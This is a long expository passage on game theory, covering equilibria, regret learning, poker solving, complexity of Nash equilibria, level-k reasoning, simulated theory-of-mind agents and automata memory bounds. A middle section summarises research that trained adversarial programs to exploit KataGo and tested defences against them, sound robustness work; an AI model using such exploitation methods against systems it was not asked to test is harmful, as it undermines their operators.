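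Suppose Anna and Ben both learn this way until neither has an average regret above *ε*. Let *x̄* and *ȳ* be their average strategies and *m* Anna's average winnings so far. Her low regret means that no fixed action would have earned her more than *m* + *ε* against *ȳ*. His means that no fixed action of his would have held her below *m* − *ε* against *x̄*. Therefore

max<sub>*x*</sub> *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) − min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x̄*, *y*) ≤ 2*ε*,

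and the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most 2*ε*. Neither learner needs to model the other's mind.

Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. If the first 100 rounds bring exploitability down to 0.1, the next 9,900 bring it to 0.01, and it takes a million rounds in total to reach 0.001. The returns diminish quickly, and an opponent's resistance isn't the cause. Later methods do better, and some need only twice as many rounds to halve the bound.

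### Poker with almost nothing left to exploit

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and three colleagues took this approach far enough to solve a form of poker in which two players bet in fixed amounts and each holds cards the other can't see. The game has about 300 trillion situations in which a player must make a decision, or about 14 trillion after the researchers merged those that differ only in the suits of the cards.

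Their program played against itself and tracked regret separately in every situation. It used a variant of regret matching that resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it starts to do well. The calculation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. The finished strategy has an exploitability of just under 0.001 big blinds a hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Folding every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand, more than 700 times as much.

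Luck in the cards hides an advantage of a thousandth of a big blind. A perfect exploiter who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 60 million hands and still couldn't show with 95% confidence that the strategy had a flaw. Modelling this opponent better therefore gains practically nothing. The program needed the computing power only once, because using the strategy just means looking up the probabilities and drawing a random number.

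Playing an equilibrium strategy for safety sacrifices less in poker than in rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, every move does equally well against a player who chooses among the three at random with equal probability, so that player never profits from anyone's mistakes. Poker players can make errors that lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them, such as folding a hand that can't lose, and an equilibrium strategy profits from those errors. It still earns less against a weak player than a strategy designed for that player would, but someone who faces many strangers, some of them very good, may well prefer it.

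A strategy's average result against many opponents can badly overstate how safe it is. Lisý and Bowling (2017) examined leading programs for no-limit hold'em, a form of poker in which players choose how much to bet. The programs had done well in competitions, but a fairly simple search for good replies beat several of them by more than 3 big blinds a hand, which is four times what they would have lost by folding every time.

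### Games that aren't zero-sum

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, whether or not the payoffs sum to zero. His proof doesn't provide a quick way to find one. Theorists describe the difficulty with a puzzle:

1. A network has 2<sup>*n*</sup> points, and each has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out.
2. A short program reports the arrows at any point someone asks about, but nobody has a map of the whole network.
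3. The solver starts at a point with an arrow going out and none coming in.
4. Following the arrows can never lead back to an earlier point, because that point would need a second arrow coming in or the start would need a first. The path must therefore end somewhere.
5. The task is to find a point, other than the start, where a path begins or ends.

An answer exists, but the path to it may run through most of the network. If *n* is 100, following it at a billion points a second could take thousands of times the age of the universe. PPAD is the class of problems that a computer can quickly convert into this puzzle, and a problem is PPAD-complete if the puzzle can also be converted into it. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) reports that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, followed by Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if a small error is acceptable. A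 fast method for two-player games in general would therefore solve every problem in the class. No such method is known, as *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) notes, but nobody has proved that none exists.

Computing a more accurate equilibrium can get much harder once the payoffs stop summing to zero. In a two-player game with *N* actions each, some approximate equilibrium with error *ε* uses about (log *N*)/*ε*² actions per player. A computer can find one by trying all combinations, in roughly *N*<sup>(log *N*)/*ε*²</sup> steps. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used a GPT-5.6 model to prove that, under two conjectures, no method can do substantially better. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, so a search that took a thousand steps would take a trillion.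 In a zero-sum game, regret matching can halve the error with four times as many rounds.

One of the two conjectures implies, roughly, that the problem stays hard when a fixed share of the players may be far from their best responses. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) listed it as unproved, but it appears as a theorem in Fortnow's list of OpenAI's results. The other, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, holds that solving the arrow puzzle takes exponential time, and it remains open. Preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude report refutations of a similar hypothesis about a different problem, but *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reported speedups are too small to contradict the PPAD version directly.

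The guarantees get weaker with more players. The error is the most any player could gain by switching strategies, so if payoffs run from 0 to 1, an error of 1 guarantees nothing. The best polynomial-time methods guarantee an error of about 0.31 with two players and 0.5 with three. Deng and colleagues proved that, if the hypothesis for PPAD holds, then for any error below 1 there is some number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee it.

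Zero-sum payoffs don't make equilibria easy to compute when there are more than two players. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that closely approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two players face two others and one side's gains are the other's losses. This differs from a two-player game because teammates who choose independently can't act as one player with one mixed strategy.

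These theorems describe the hardest games of a given size, and many real games may be far easier. Even so, the theorems weaken one reason to expect that getting better at social prediction eventually stops helping. If nobody can calculate an equilibrium, the players probably aren't in one, and someone who understands how they actually choose may have a lasting advantage.

A correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium. A trusted signal gives each player private advice, and no player gains by being the only one to ignore it, as when drivers obey a traffic light. In games small enough to write out as a table of payoffs, a correlated equilibrium can also be found by linear programming, and players who minimise a suitable kind of regret approach one without a central planner. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Sandholm, 2026) shows that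 this computational advantage disappears in some games with too many strategies to list, where computing even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

### When equilibrium play isn't safe

Even a player who already knows an equilibrium may get little protection from it. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, even though each is following part of an equilibrium. They have to predict each other or share a convention, because neither can work out which side to choose from the payoffs alone. This kind of failure can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player is safe against every strategy of the other.

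With three players, an equilibrium strategy may not protect a player from losing on average, even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them agree always to show heads, the third, still following her equilibrium strategy, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. If the pair instead choose their common side at random each round, she can't do better with any other strategy, so her intelligence would be more useful for breaking up the alliance than for choosing a side.

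She can always calculate the worst that could happen by treating everyone else as a single opponent, which turns the problem back into a two-player zero-sum game. But the guaranteed result may be poor. In the coin game, it is the same loss of 1 a round.

The guarantee also assumes that a player knows the rules. Billings had to ask entrants not to tamper with the tournament program or with the records of moves other programs relied on. An unbeatable rock-paper-scissors strategy offers no protection against an opponent who can edit the score. In business or war, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves, and a more capable opponent may find one the other side never considered. More capacity can therefore keep helping a player discover new moves after it has stopped improving the choice among known ones.

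### Go programs that lose to weaker players

Go has two players, zero-sum payoffs and no hidden information, so an unexploitable strategy exists and doesn't need to be random, but nobody knows what it is. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger on average than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the second program.

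The second program won by letting KataGo surround a group of its stones and then slowly surrounding the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo didn't detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it, a mistake that a moderately good human player wouldn't make. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo bot.

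More computation reduced the weakness but did not remove it. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, far more than it needs to beat professionals, it still lost about 72% of the games. Its developers then trained it on examples of the attack. Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, usually with a variation of it.

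KataGo's rating measures how it does against its usual opponents, but its exploitability depends on the most damaging opponent it could meet. Self-play had raised the rating greatly but left a weakness that almost nobody had thought to look for. The attackers had a large advantage because they could play millions of practice games against a fixed copy of the program. An opponent who could learn only from a few real games, while the program kept learning too, would have much more trouble finding such a weakness.

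## How many steps of "I think that you think" are worth taking

Real opponents rarely play an equilibrium strategy, so a player can gain by predicting them. If they also reason about each other, the player has to judge how many steps of reasoning they take. Economists study this with a guessing game. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

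Players at depth 0 pick numbers at random without reasoning about the others, so their guesses average 50. A depth-1 player expects this and guesses two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A depth-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a depth-3 player guesses 14.8. At depth *k* the guess is 50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>, which approaches 0 as *k* grows. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, because if everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing their own guess.

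Economists call this scheme level-*k* reasoning. Psychologists call the same nesting *k*-th order theory of mind, where theory of mind is the ability to understand and predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires.

Reasoning all the way to 0 usually loses. Suppose everyone else is at depth 1 and guesses 33.3, so the winning number is 22.2.

| Depth | Guess | Distance from the winning number |
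|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone else) | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 15.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.2 |

A depth-2 player guesses the winning number exactly. A lone depth-3 player would still beat the crowd, but would lose to anyone at depth 2. A player at depth 4 or more does worse than the crowd. The best depth is one more than everyone else's. Each step is only a multiplication, so calculating faster hardly helps, but a good estimate of how many steps the others take helps a lot.

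### How deeply people reason

In Nagel's experiments with the game, reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), most first guesses were near those of depth 1 or 2. The guesses fell towards 0 as the same groups played more rounds. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people typically reach depth 1 or 2 even when laboratories give them ample time and writing materials. Behavioural economists attribute this more to limits on working memory and attention, among other things, than to weak arithmetic.

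However, a guess doesn't show how deeply someone can reason. A person who could continue to depth 10 but expects everyone else to stop at depth 1 should also guess 22.2. Guesses that reflect only a few steps may therefore come partly from people who could go further but see no reason to.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, allowed for a population of mixed depths. Each player in their model assumes that nobody else reasons as deeply, and chooses the best response to the mix of shallower players. As *Cognitive Hierarchy* explains, the share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution:

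*f*(*k*) = *e*<sup>−*τ*</sup>*τ*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!

The average number of steps, *τ*, determines all the shares. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 fits data from many games.

The next table applies this average to the guessing game. In the third column, players believe that everyone else takes exactly one step fewer than they do. In the last column, they know the proportions of players who take each smaller number of steps, as in Camerer and colleagues' model.

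| Depth | Share of players | Guess, expecting one depth | Guess, expecting a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Winning number | | 20.2 | 22.3 |

Players who expect everyone else to reason to a single depth do best at depth 2 and overshoot after that. Players who expect a mix of depths never overshoot, but their later steps help little. The first step brings their guess 16.7 closer to the winning number, the second 6.7, the third 2.8 and the fourth 1.1. Deep reasoning therefore hurts only players who forget that many people barely reason at all.

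Greater cognitive ability can help with this kind of judgement. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) describes research in which people with higher ability understand the strategic situation better, which helps them form beliefs about others and choose well given those beliefs.

### Simulated players in four competitive games

A one-off game can't show whether depth pays against an opponent who keeps adapting. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested this with simulated players, or agents, that met the same opponent many times. They used four zero-sum games, in all of which an agent could break even by playing at random:

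- Ordinary rock-paper-scissors.
- A version with five actions (wood, metal, fire, water and earth), each of which beats one other action and loses to one.
- Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, which also has five actions, but each beats two others and loses to two.
- Limited Bidding, in which both players hold tokens worth 1 to 5 and play one token in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round, and players can use each token only once, so they have to plan ahead.

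A depth-0 agent estimates how likely the opponent is to play each action and chooses its best response. This is one step more than a depth-0 player takes in the guessing game, so the depths in the two kinds of study don't match exactly. After each round, the agent multiplies all its estimated probabilities by 1 − *λ* and adds *λ* to the probability of the action it just saw. Its learning speed, *λ*, ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the agent expects the opponent to repeat her last move, and at 0 it never learns.

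A depth-1 agent also keeps track of its own moves, because a depth-0 opponent would be learning from them. It predicts that the opponent will do what it would do in her place. For example, if an agent estimates from the opponent's past moves that she will play rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, a depth-0 agent would play paper. But if she would estimate from the agent's past moves that it will play rock 40% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 10%, her best response is also paper. If the depth-1 agent has 90% confidence in this prediction and otherwise relies on its estimate from her past moves, it puts the chance that she plays paper at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93%, so it plays scissors.

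The agent then adjusts its confidence, *c*, to *λ* + (1 − *λ*)*c* if its prediction was correct and to (1 − *λ*)*c* if it was wrong. Deeper agents make one more prediction for each extra level of depth. They gain confidence in a deeper prediction only when it was right and the shallower ones were wrong. All agents start with zero confidence, so even a depth-4 agent begins by playing like a depth-0 agent and reasons more deeply only when the evidence supports it.

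De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent that reasoned one step less deeply, at learning speeds from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.02. For each combination of speeds, they averaged the scores over 500 trials of 20 games. In Limited Bidding, each trial lasted 50 games, and the caption to those results gives 50 trials instead of 500.

| Contest | Rock-paper-scissors | Five actions, each beats one | Five actions, each beats two | Limited Bidding |
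|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 against 0 | Clear win | Clear win | Usually a win, by less | Clear win |
| Depth 2 against 1 | Clear win | Clear win | A win if it learns fast | Clear win |
| Depth 3 against 2 | Narrow win | Narrow win | Depends on learning speeds | Barely ahead |
| Depth 4 against 3 | Faster learner wins | Faster learner wins | Mostly the faster learner | Usually a tie |

In rock-paper-scissors, a depth-1 agent with a learning speed above 0.1 outscored a depth-0 agent, and it won almost every round when both learned fast. A fast-learning depth-0 agent is easy to predict because it reacts strongly to the latest move. Depth 2 did almost as well against depth 1. But depth 3 averaged more than half a point a round against depth 2 only when the depth-2 agent didn't learn, and a fast-learning depth-3 agent lost on average to some slow learners. In Limited Bidding, on a scale from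 −1 to 1, depth 2 averaged 0.13 less against depth 1 than depth 1 did against depth 0.

Rock-paper-scissors might exaggerate the decline because it has only three moves, so a deeper agent's extra prediction often repeats a shallower one. The first five-action game tests this explanation, since each action still has exactly one best response but the game allows five different predictions. The extra actions helped the depth-3 agent against an opponent that never learned. Against depth-2 opponents that learned, its advantage stayed small, and learning speed still determined whether depth 4 or depth 3 won. The small number of moves was therefore not the main cause of the decline.

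De Weerd and colleagues found a better explanation in how the agents adapt to each other. When a depth-3 agent meets a depth-2 agent, both start at depth 0 and find that their depth-1 model predicts the other correctly. Both then play at depth 1, which makes their depth-2 models accurate, so both move up to depth 2. None of the depth-2 agent's models now fits its opponent, so it loses confidence in all of them and goes back to playing at depth 0. The depth-3 agent drops to depth 1 to take advantage, but the depth-2 agent can recognise depth-1 play and starts to climb again. The depth-2 agent is hard to predict because it keeps changing its behaviour when its models stop fitting.

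Cognitive capacity may also have better uses than a third or fourth step. In rock-paper-scissors, De Weerd and colleagues' agents seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from modelling her beliefs. In Limited Bidding, modelling her beliefs gave benefits that memory alone didn't.

### When evolution selects the depth

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) obtained a result in *Theory of Mind* that looks quite different. Their agents also ranged from depth 0 to depth 4 but learned by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. An agent at depth 2 or above had to infer how deep its opponent was, how quickly it learned and how randomly it acted.

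Devaine and colleagues simulated all 25 pairings of depths in two games. In hide-and-seek, one player hides in one of two places and the other wins by choosing the same place. In the battle of the sexes, a coordination game, two people prefer different outings, but both would rather go out together than separately. They ran each pairing 500 times and compared payoffs after 512 rounds.

In hide-and-seek, the deeper agent won every pairing of unequal depths, but its winnings shrank as the gap widened, so a depth-1 agent took more from a depth-0 opponent than a depth-4 agent did. The deeper agent has to consider more explanations for what it sees, which makes its predictions less accurate. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost of sophistication, and it would remain even with unlimited computation.

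Depth helped much less with coordination. Pairs of depth-0 agents and pairs of depth-1 agents failed to coordinate, but every other pairing did well, and depths beyond 2 brought no further advantage. Depth-1 agents with deeper partners earned the highest payoffs, presumably because those partners could predict them and go along with what they wanted. When two depth-2 agents met, one came to treat its partner as depth 0 and the other as depth 1. Both were wrong, but because their mistakes differed, they stopped getting in each other's way.

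Devaine and colleagues then let the types compete over many generations. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the population at depth *i*, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> its average payoff and *F̄* the average payoff of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

d*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*F*<sub>*i*</sub> − *F̄*).

Types that score above average become more common, and the others become rarer. When all encounters were competitive, depth 0 died out first, then depths 1, 2 and 3, leaving only depth 4. When enough encounters were cooperative, the population settled on a mixture of depths 1 and 2. Longer games needed a smaller share of cooperative encounters to produce this mixture.

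The competitive result partly conflicts with De Weerd and colleagues, who found no general advantage for depth 4 over depth 3. One reason is that they measured how much a deeper agent wins by, while under natural selection the deepest type can take over completely even if its last step adds only a small advantage. If one of two types earns 1% more in every generation, it grows from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations.

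De Weerd and colleagues' agents also assume that the opponent learns as fast as they do, and they had 20 or 50 games to adapt, although trials of 100 games gave similar results. Devaine and colleagues' agents estimate the opponent's learning and had 512 rounds to do it. Learning more accurately over a long contest probably lets a deep agent benefit from its extra models. In both studies, the first steps helped considerably, while the advantage from later ones was smaller or harder to obtain. Neither study tested agents deeper than 4, so the deepest agent's win doesn't show that depth 10 would beat depth 9.

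A third simulation produced a limit on reasoning depth without a cooperation bonus or a penalty for thinking. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, used the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game or pass. The pot starts at 0.50 and doubles with each pass. Whoever ends the game takes 80% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody ends the game within four turns, the pot reaches 8 and the first player gets 80% of it.

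At the fourth turn, the second player gets 3.20 by taking but only 1.60 by passing, so he should take. The first player can foresee this, so she should take at the third turn. The same reasoning leads back to the first turn, where she takes 0.40 and leaves him 0.10, although both would get far more if they kept passing for a while. In experiments with people, most games end between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

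Lenaerts and colleagues gave each agent a fixed belief about when others would take the pot and a reasoning depth from 0 to 4. Agents could make a mistake at each step of reasoning. The version that best fitted the human data had an error rate of about 19%. In that version, depth 2 became the most common and depth 4 the rarest. The agents that became common reasoned to a moderate depth and were too optimistic about how long others would wait, which kept them in the game while the pot grew.

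The exact depth depends heavily on the set-up. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate and the strength of selection to match human behaviour, so this agreement isn't independent evidence for why people stop at depth 2. Two other rules of reasoning favoured depths 0 and 1. When the pot stayed the same size, agents with little or no depth did best. Lenaerts and colleagues also describe earlier work by Stahl, in which deeper players had no evolutionary advantage because a shallow player who happens to choose the right action earns just as much.

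### Deception and scepticism

Deeper reasoning may also stop helping because the other side starts ignoring what you do. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller of apples and oranges. The buyer first walks to one fruit and eats it while the seller watches. The seller then sets prices, and the buyer purchases one fruit. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values.

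Depths in this study start at −1, for a buyer who ignores the seller. She chooses the fruit that is worth more to her after subtracting the distance to it. If she walks 8 steps to an apple when an orange is 2 steps away, the apple must be worth at least 8 to her (apart from a little randomness in her choices). A depth-0 seller works this out and charges just under 8.

A depth-1 buyer anticipates how the seller will set the price. When the apple is very close, she takes it even if she prefers oranges. The seller concludes that she likes apples and lowers the price of oranges, which she then buys. The deception leaves her better off because the walk to the apple is so short.

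A depth-2 seller knows this trick. When one fruit is so close that a buyer of either taste would take it, he learns nothing from her choice and prices both fruits the same. When she walks a long way for a fruit, he still takes that as evidence that she prefers it, because walking so far just to mislead him would take a lot of effort. A depth-3 buyer anticipates all of this, but she can mislead him only slightly, when the fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise she has to behave much like a depth-1 buyer.

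The seller blocked the buyer who reasoned more deeply by ignoring signals that were easy to fake, much as a player can defeat a pattern-seeking opponent by moving at random. He didn't need to outthink every possible deception. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in settings like this one. But they used a single short interaction with a few possible moves, and a buyer who could also talk or build a reputation might find new ways to mislead.

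Scepticism can also hurt the seller, because each of these agents assumes that the other reasons exactly one step less deeply. A depth-2 seller therefore distrusts even a naive buyer whose choice is honest, so he ignores good information and sets worse prices. Alon and colleagues describe related work on a repeated game in which reasoning too deeply led agents to stop trusting each other and lose money.

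### What nesting costs

Even where another step would help, it may take too much computation. To plan at depth *k*, one of Alon and colleagues' agents has to solve |*M*|<sup>*k*</sup> planning problems, where |*M*| is the number of models of an agent it considers possible. With ten models, depth 2 requires 100 problems, depth 4 requires 10,000 and depth 6 requires a million.

With enough computing power to solve *C* problems, the greatest depth an agent can reach is

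*k* = log *C*/log |*M*|.

If |*M*| is 10, each tenfold increase in computing power adds one step, so a computer a thousand times as fast can take only three more. The later steps tend to be worth less, so the returns to computation fall faster than they did in chess, where each tenfold increase went with about the same gain in rating.

The formula applies to agents that nest one full model inside another. Better methods can avoid much of this computation. Iocaine Powder, for example, considered only three replies to each prediction, and De Weerd and colleagues' agents need only one model for each depth because they assume that the opponent learns as they do.

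Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) found another way around the problem in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. They wanted an agent that cooperates with others like itself and refuses to help selfish ones, which requires understanding why someone else refuses to help. If Alice gives Bob nothing, she may be selfish, or she may be a cooperator who thinks Bob is selfish. To tell which, Bob needs a model of what Alice believes about him, and her beliefs depend on what she thinks he believes about her.

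Nesting these beliefs would again take exponentially more work. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead have each agent keep a record of what both players have seen. Bob models Alice's beliefs as those an outsider would hold after watching only these shared events. Alice models Bob's beliefs from the same record, so neither needs an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

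*U*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *B*<sub>*ij*</sub>*R*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is its own payoff, *R*<sub>*j*</sub> is another player's payoff and *B*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability it gives to player *j* being the same type of agent. Suppose it can pay 1 to give someone else 3. Giving has a value of 3*B* − 1, so the agent gives whenever *B* is above one third. It starts at one half and is therefore generous to strangers, but it soon stops giving to someone who takes without returning anything.

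Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in populations of ten, in randomly generated games where the options and payoffs kept changing. The agent became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. In games of nine rounds, it did better than selfish agents as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were accidental. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard test of cooperation, it also beat simpler rules such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Those rules failed when more than about 10% of actions were accidental, because they can't weigh one bad action against a long history of good ones.

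The shortcut depends on both players having seen the same events. In games where players never met twice but could watch each other, selfish agents won once observers misread about 7.5% of actions. Below that error rate, modelling other minds created gains that both players could share, unlike in hide-and-seek, where everything the deeper agent wins comes from the shallower one.

### Opponents who might be deeper

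Most of these simulations questionably assume that the other player reasons less deeply. Camerer and colleagues' players believe that nobody else reasons as far as they do, and De Weerd's and Devaine's agents have no model of an opponent at their own depth. When Devaine and colleagues paired equals in hide-and-seek, each agent almost always estimated that the other was exactly one step below it, the closest estimate available to it, and its predictions were no better than chance.

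A real player who keeps losing can suspect that her opponent is ahead of her and, in a game like hide-and-seek, protect herself by playing at random. The simulated players never switch to random play when they are losing, so the contests probably overstate how much deeper reasoning would gain against a cautious opponent. Devaine and colleagues added agents that always play the equilibrium, and these never became a stable part of the population. But an agent that looks for weaknesses and randomises only when it is losing would be a harder test. De Weerd and colleagues suggest a milder defence, in which agents choose better actions more often but not every time.

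The assumption also makes it unclear what "depth" measures. As Devaine and colleagues point out, an agent at depth *k* behaves exactly like one with unlimited depth who is convinced that nobody else goes beyond *k* − 1. If evolution favours depth 2, it may be favouring an accurate belief about other people rather than a limit on what the agent could work out. Without the assumption, agents can consider others who reason as deeply as they do, but then each has to model the other's model of itself, and the chain has no natural end.

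One experiment shows how much people's beliefs about their opponent can matter. In Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau's *The Social Bayesian Brain* (2014), 26 participants repeatedly chose between two options against programs of different reasoning depths. The options and feedback were the same in every session. In half of the sessions, the game was described as hide-and-seek and participants were led to believe they were playing each other. In the other half, they thought they were choosing between slot machines.

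Participants beat the deeper programs when they thought they were playing people, but lost to them when they thought they were gambling. Their cognitive capacity and the kind of data they had were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether they treated their opponent as having intentions. The sample was small, but the finding fits the simulations, in which the most reliable step is from treating an opponent as a pattern to treating her as a reasoner.

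### Measuring depth in language models

Computers don't share the human limits on working memory, so large language models might be able to reason more deeply than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that the computing budget, the length of text they can process and their training data limit their depth instead.

That depth is hard to measure because the guessing game has been famous for decades, and a model that guesses 22 may be repeating what it has read. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) argues that earlier studies examined whether language models act strategically without isolating how they do it. It proposes varying how strongly the players' results depend on each other and what feedback they receive, to distinguish nested reasoning from continuing a pattern.

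*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) separates two skills that the guessing game mixes together. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B in four games against opponents at depths 0 to 9, so the correct replies require depths 1 to 10. In one condition, the instructions describe how the opponent reasons, and the model only has to carry out the steps. In the other, the model sees a sample of the opponent's past actions and has to infer the depth.

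One of the four games is the 11–20 game. In its usual form, each player asks for a sum between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. A depth-0 player asks for 20, a depth-1 player asks for 19, and so on, so each request corresponds to a depth.

For a player who wants to win, the second skill, telling how deeply opponents reason, is the scarcer one. A program that takes ten steps in the guessing game guesses 0.9. Against a population that averages 1.5 steps, the winning number is above 20, so the program's guess is further off than a depth-1 player's. A program that can tell how deeply its opponents reason needs only two or three steps to do well.

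*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) measures this second skill in rock-paper-scissors. It fits the same mathematical model to the choices of people and language models to estimate each player's depth and, separately, how strongly the player responds to evidence about the opponent's depth.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that such tests should find larger models reasoning more deeply and, past a certain size, moving towards the equilibrium and away from human choices. In a guessing game against people, a larger model would then lose more often unless it allowed for how people play. A second hypothesis is that a language model's depth of reasoning depends on the general type of game and stays fixed throughout, while people adjust theirs. An opponent who discovered that depth could stay one step ahead for the rest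 of the game.

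## When one player can compute more than the other

One player can have an advantage over another in memory as well as in depth of reasoning, and game theorists have worked out how much extra memory it takes to win. They model each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its move, and after each round that state and the opponent's move determine its next state.

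The standard test is matching pennies. Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Ben wins 1 from Anna if the coins match, and she wins 1 from him if they differ. If Anna could toss a fair coin every round, she would break even on average against anyone, but these automata can't toss coins. Anna can pick her machine at random before the game, but after that its moves follow a fixed rule, which Ben might learn.

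### How much more memory Ben needs

If Anna's machine has one state, it shows the same side every time. Ben needs two states, one for heads and one for tails. He stays in the same state after a win and switches after a loss, so he loses at most once.

With two states, Anna's machine can also alternate. To beat it, Ben's machine must eventually settle into a loop of states whose moves copy hers. It needs a one-state loop for constant heads, another for constant tails and a two-state loop for alternation. These loops can't share a state, because the current state and a win together determine the next state, so Ben's machine needs at least four states. If Anna's machine has three states, it can also repeat heads-heads-tails or heads-tails-tails, and each of these patterns requires another three-state loop.

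| Anna's states | New patterns her last state allows | States Ben needs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 99 | 1,966 |
| 20 | 52,377 | 2,094,958 |

In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) used this kind of count to prove that a machine needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup> states to beat every *n*-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. He also proved that 2<sup>*n*</sup> times some fixed power of *n* is enough.

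*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991; journal version 1993) proved that Ben needs a much larger machine than Anna's even for a smaller advantage. Suppose Anna's machine has *n* states and Ben's has *Q*(*n*), with *Q*(*n*) at least *n*. In any two-player zero-sum game, if ln *Q*(*n*)/*n* approaches zero as *n* grows, the average payoff approaches the value of a single round. That value is zero in matching pennies, so Ben gains almost nothing from having *n*<sup>2</sup> or even *n*<sup>100</sup> states once *n* is large enough.

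To defend herself, Anna tosses a coin *n* times before the game and builds a machine that repeats those *n* results for ever, ignoring Ben. Ben's machine starts each cycle in one of its *m* states, and from any given state it has an even chance of guessing each toss correctly. The probability that it guesses a share *q* or more of the *n* tosses correctly from that state is at most 2<sup>−*nG*</sup>, where *G* is the growth rate, in doublings per bet, of Kelly's gambler when his tips are right with probability *q*. The chance that any of the *m* states does this well is therefore at most *m* × 2<sup>−*nG*</sup>, so Ben needs roughly 2<sup>*nG*</sup> states to have a real chance. The table applies this to a cycle of 1,000 moves.

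| Share of rounds Ben wins | States he needs, at least | The same memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 150 | 7 |
| 60% | about 560 million | 29 |
| 75% | about 10<sup>57</sup> | 189 |
| 90% | about 10<sup>160</sup> | 531 |
| 99% | about 10<sup>277</sup> | 919 |

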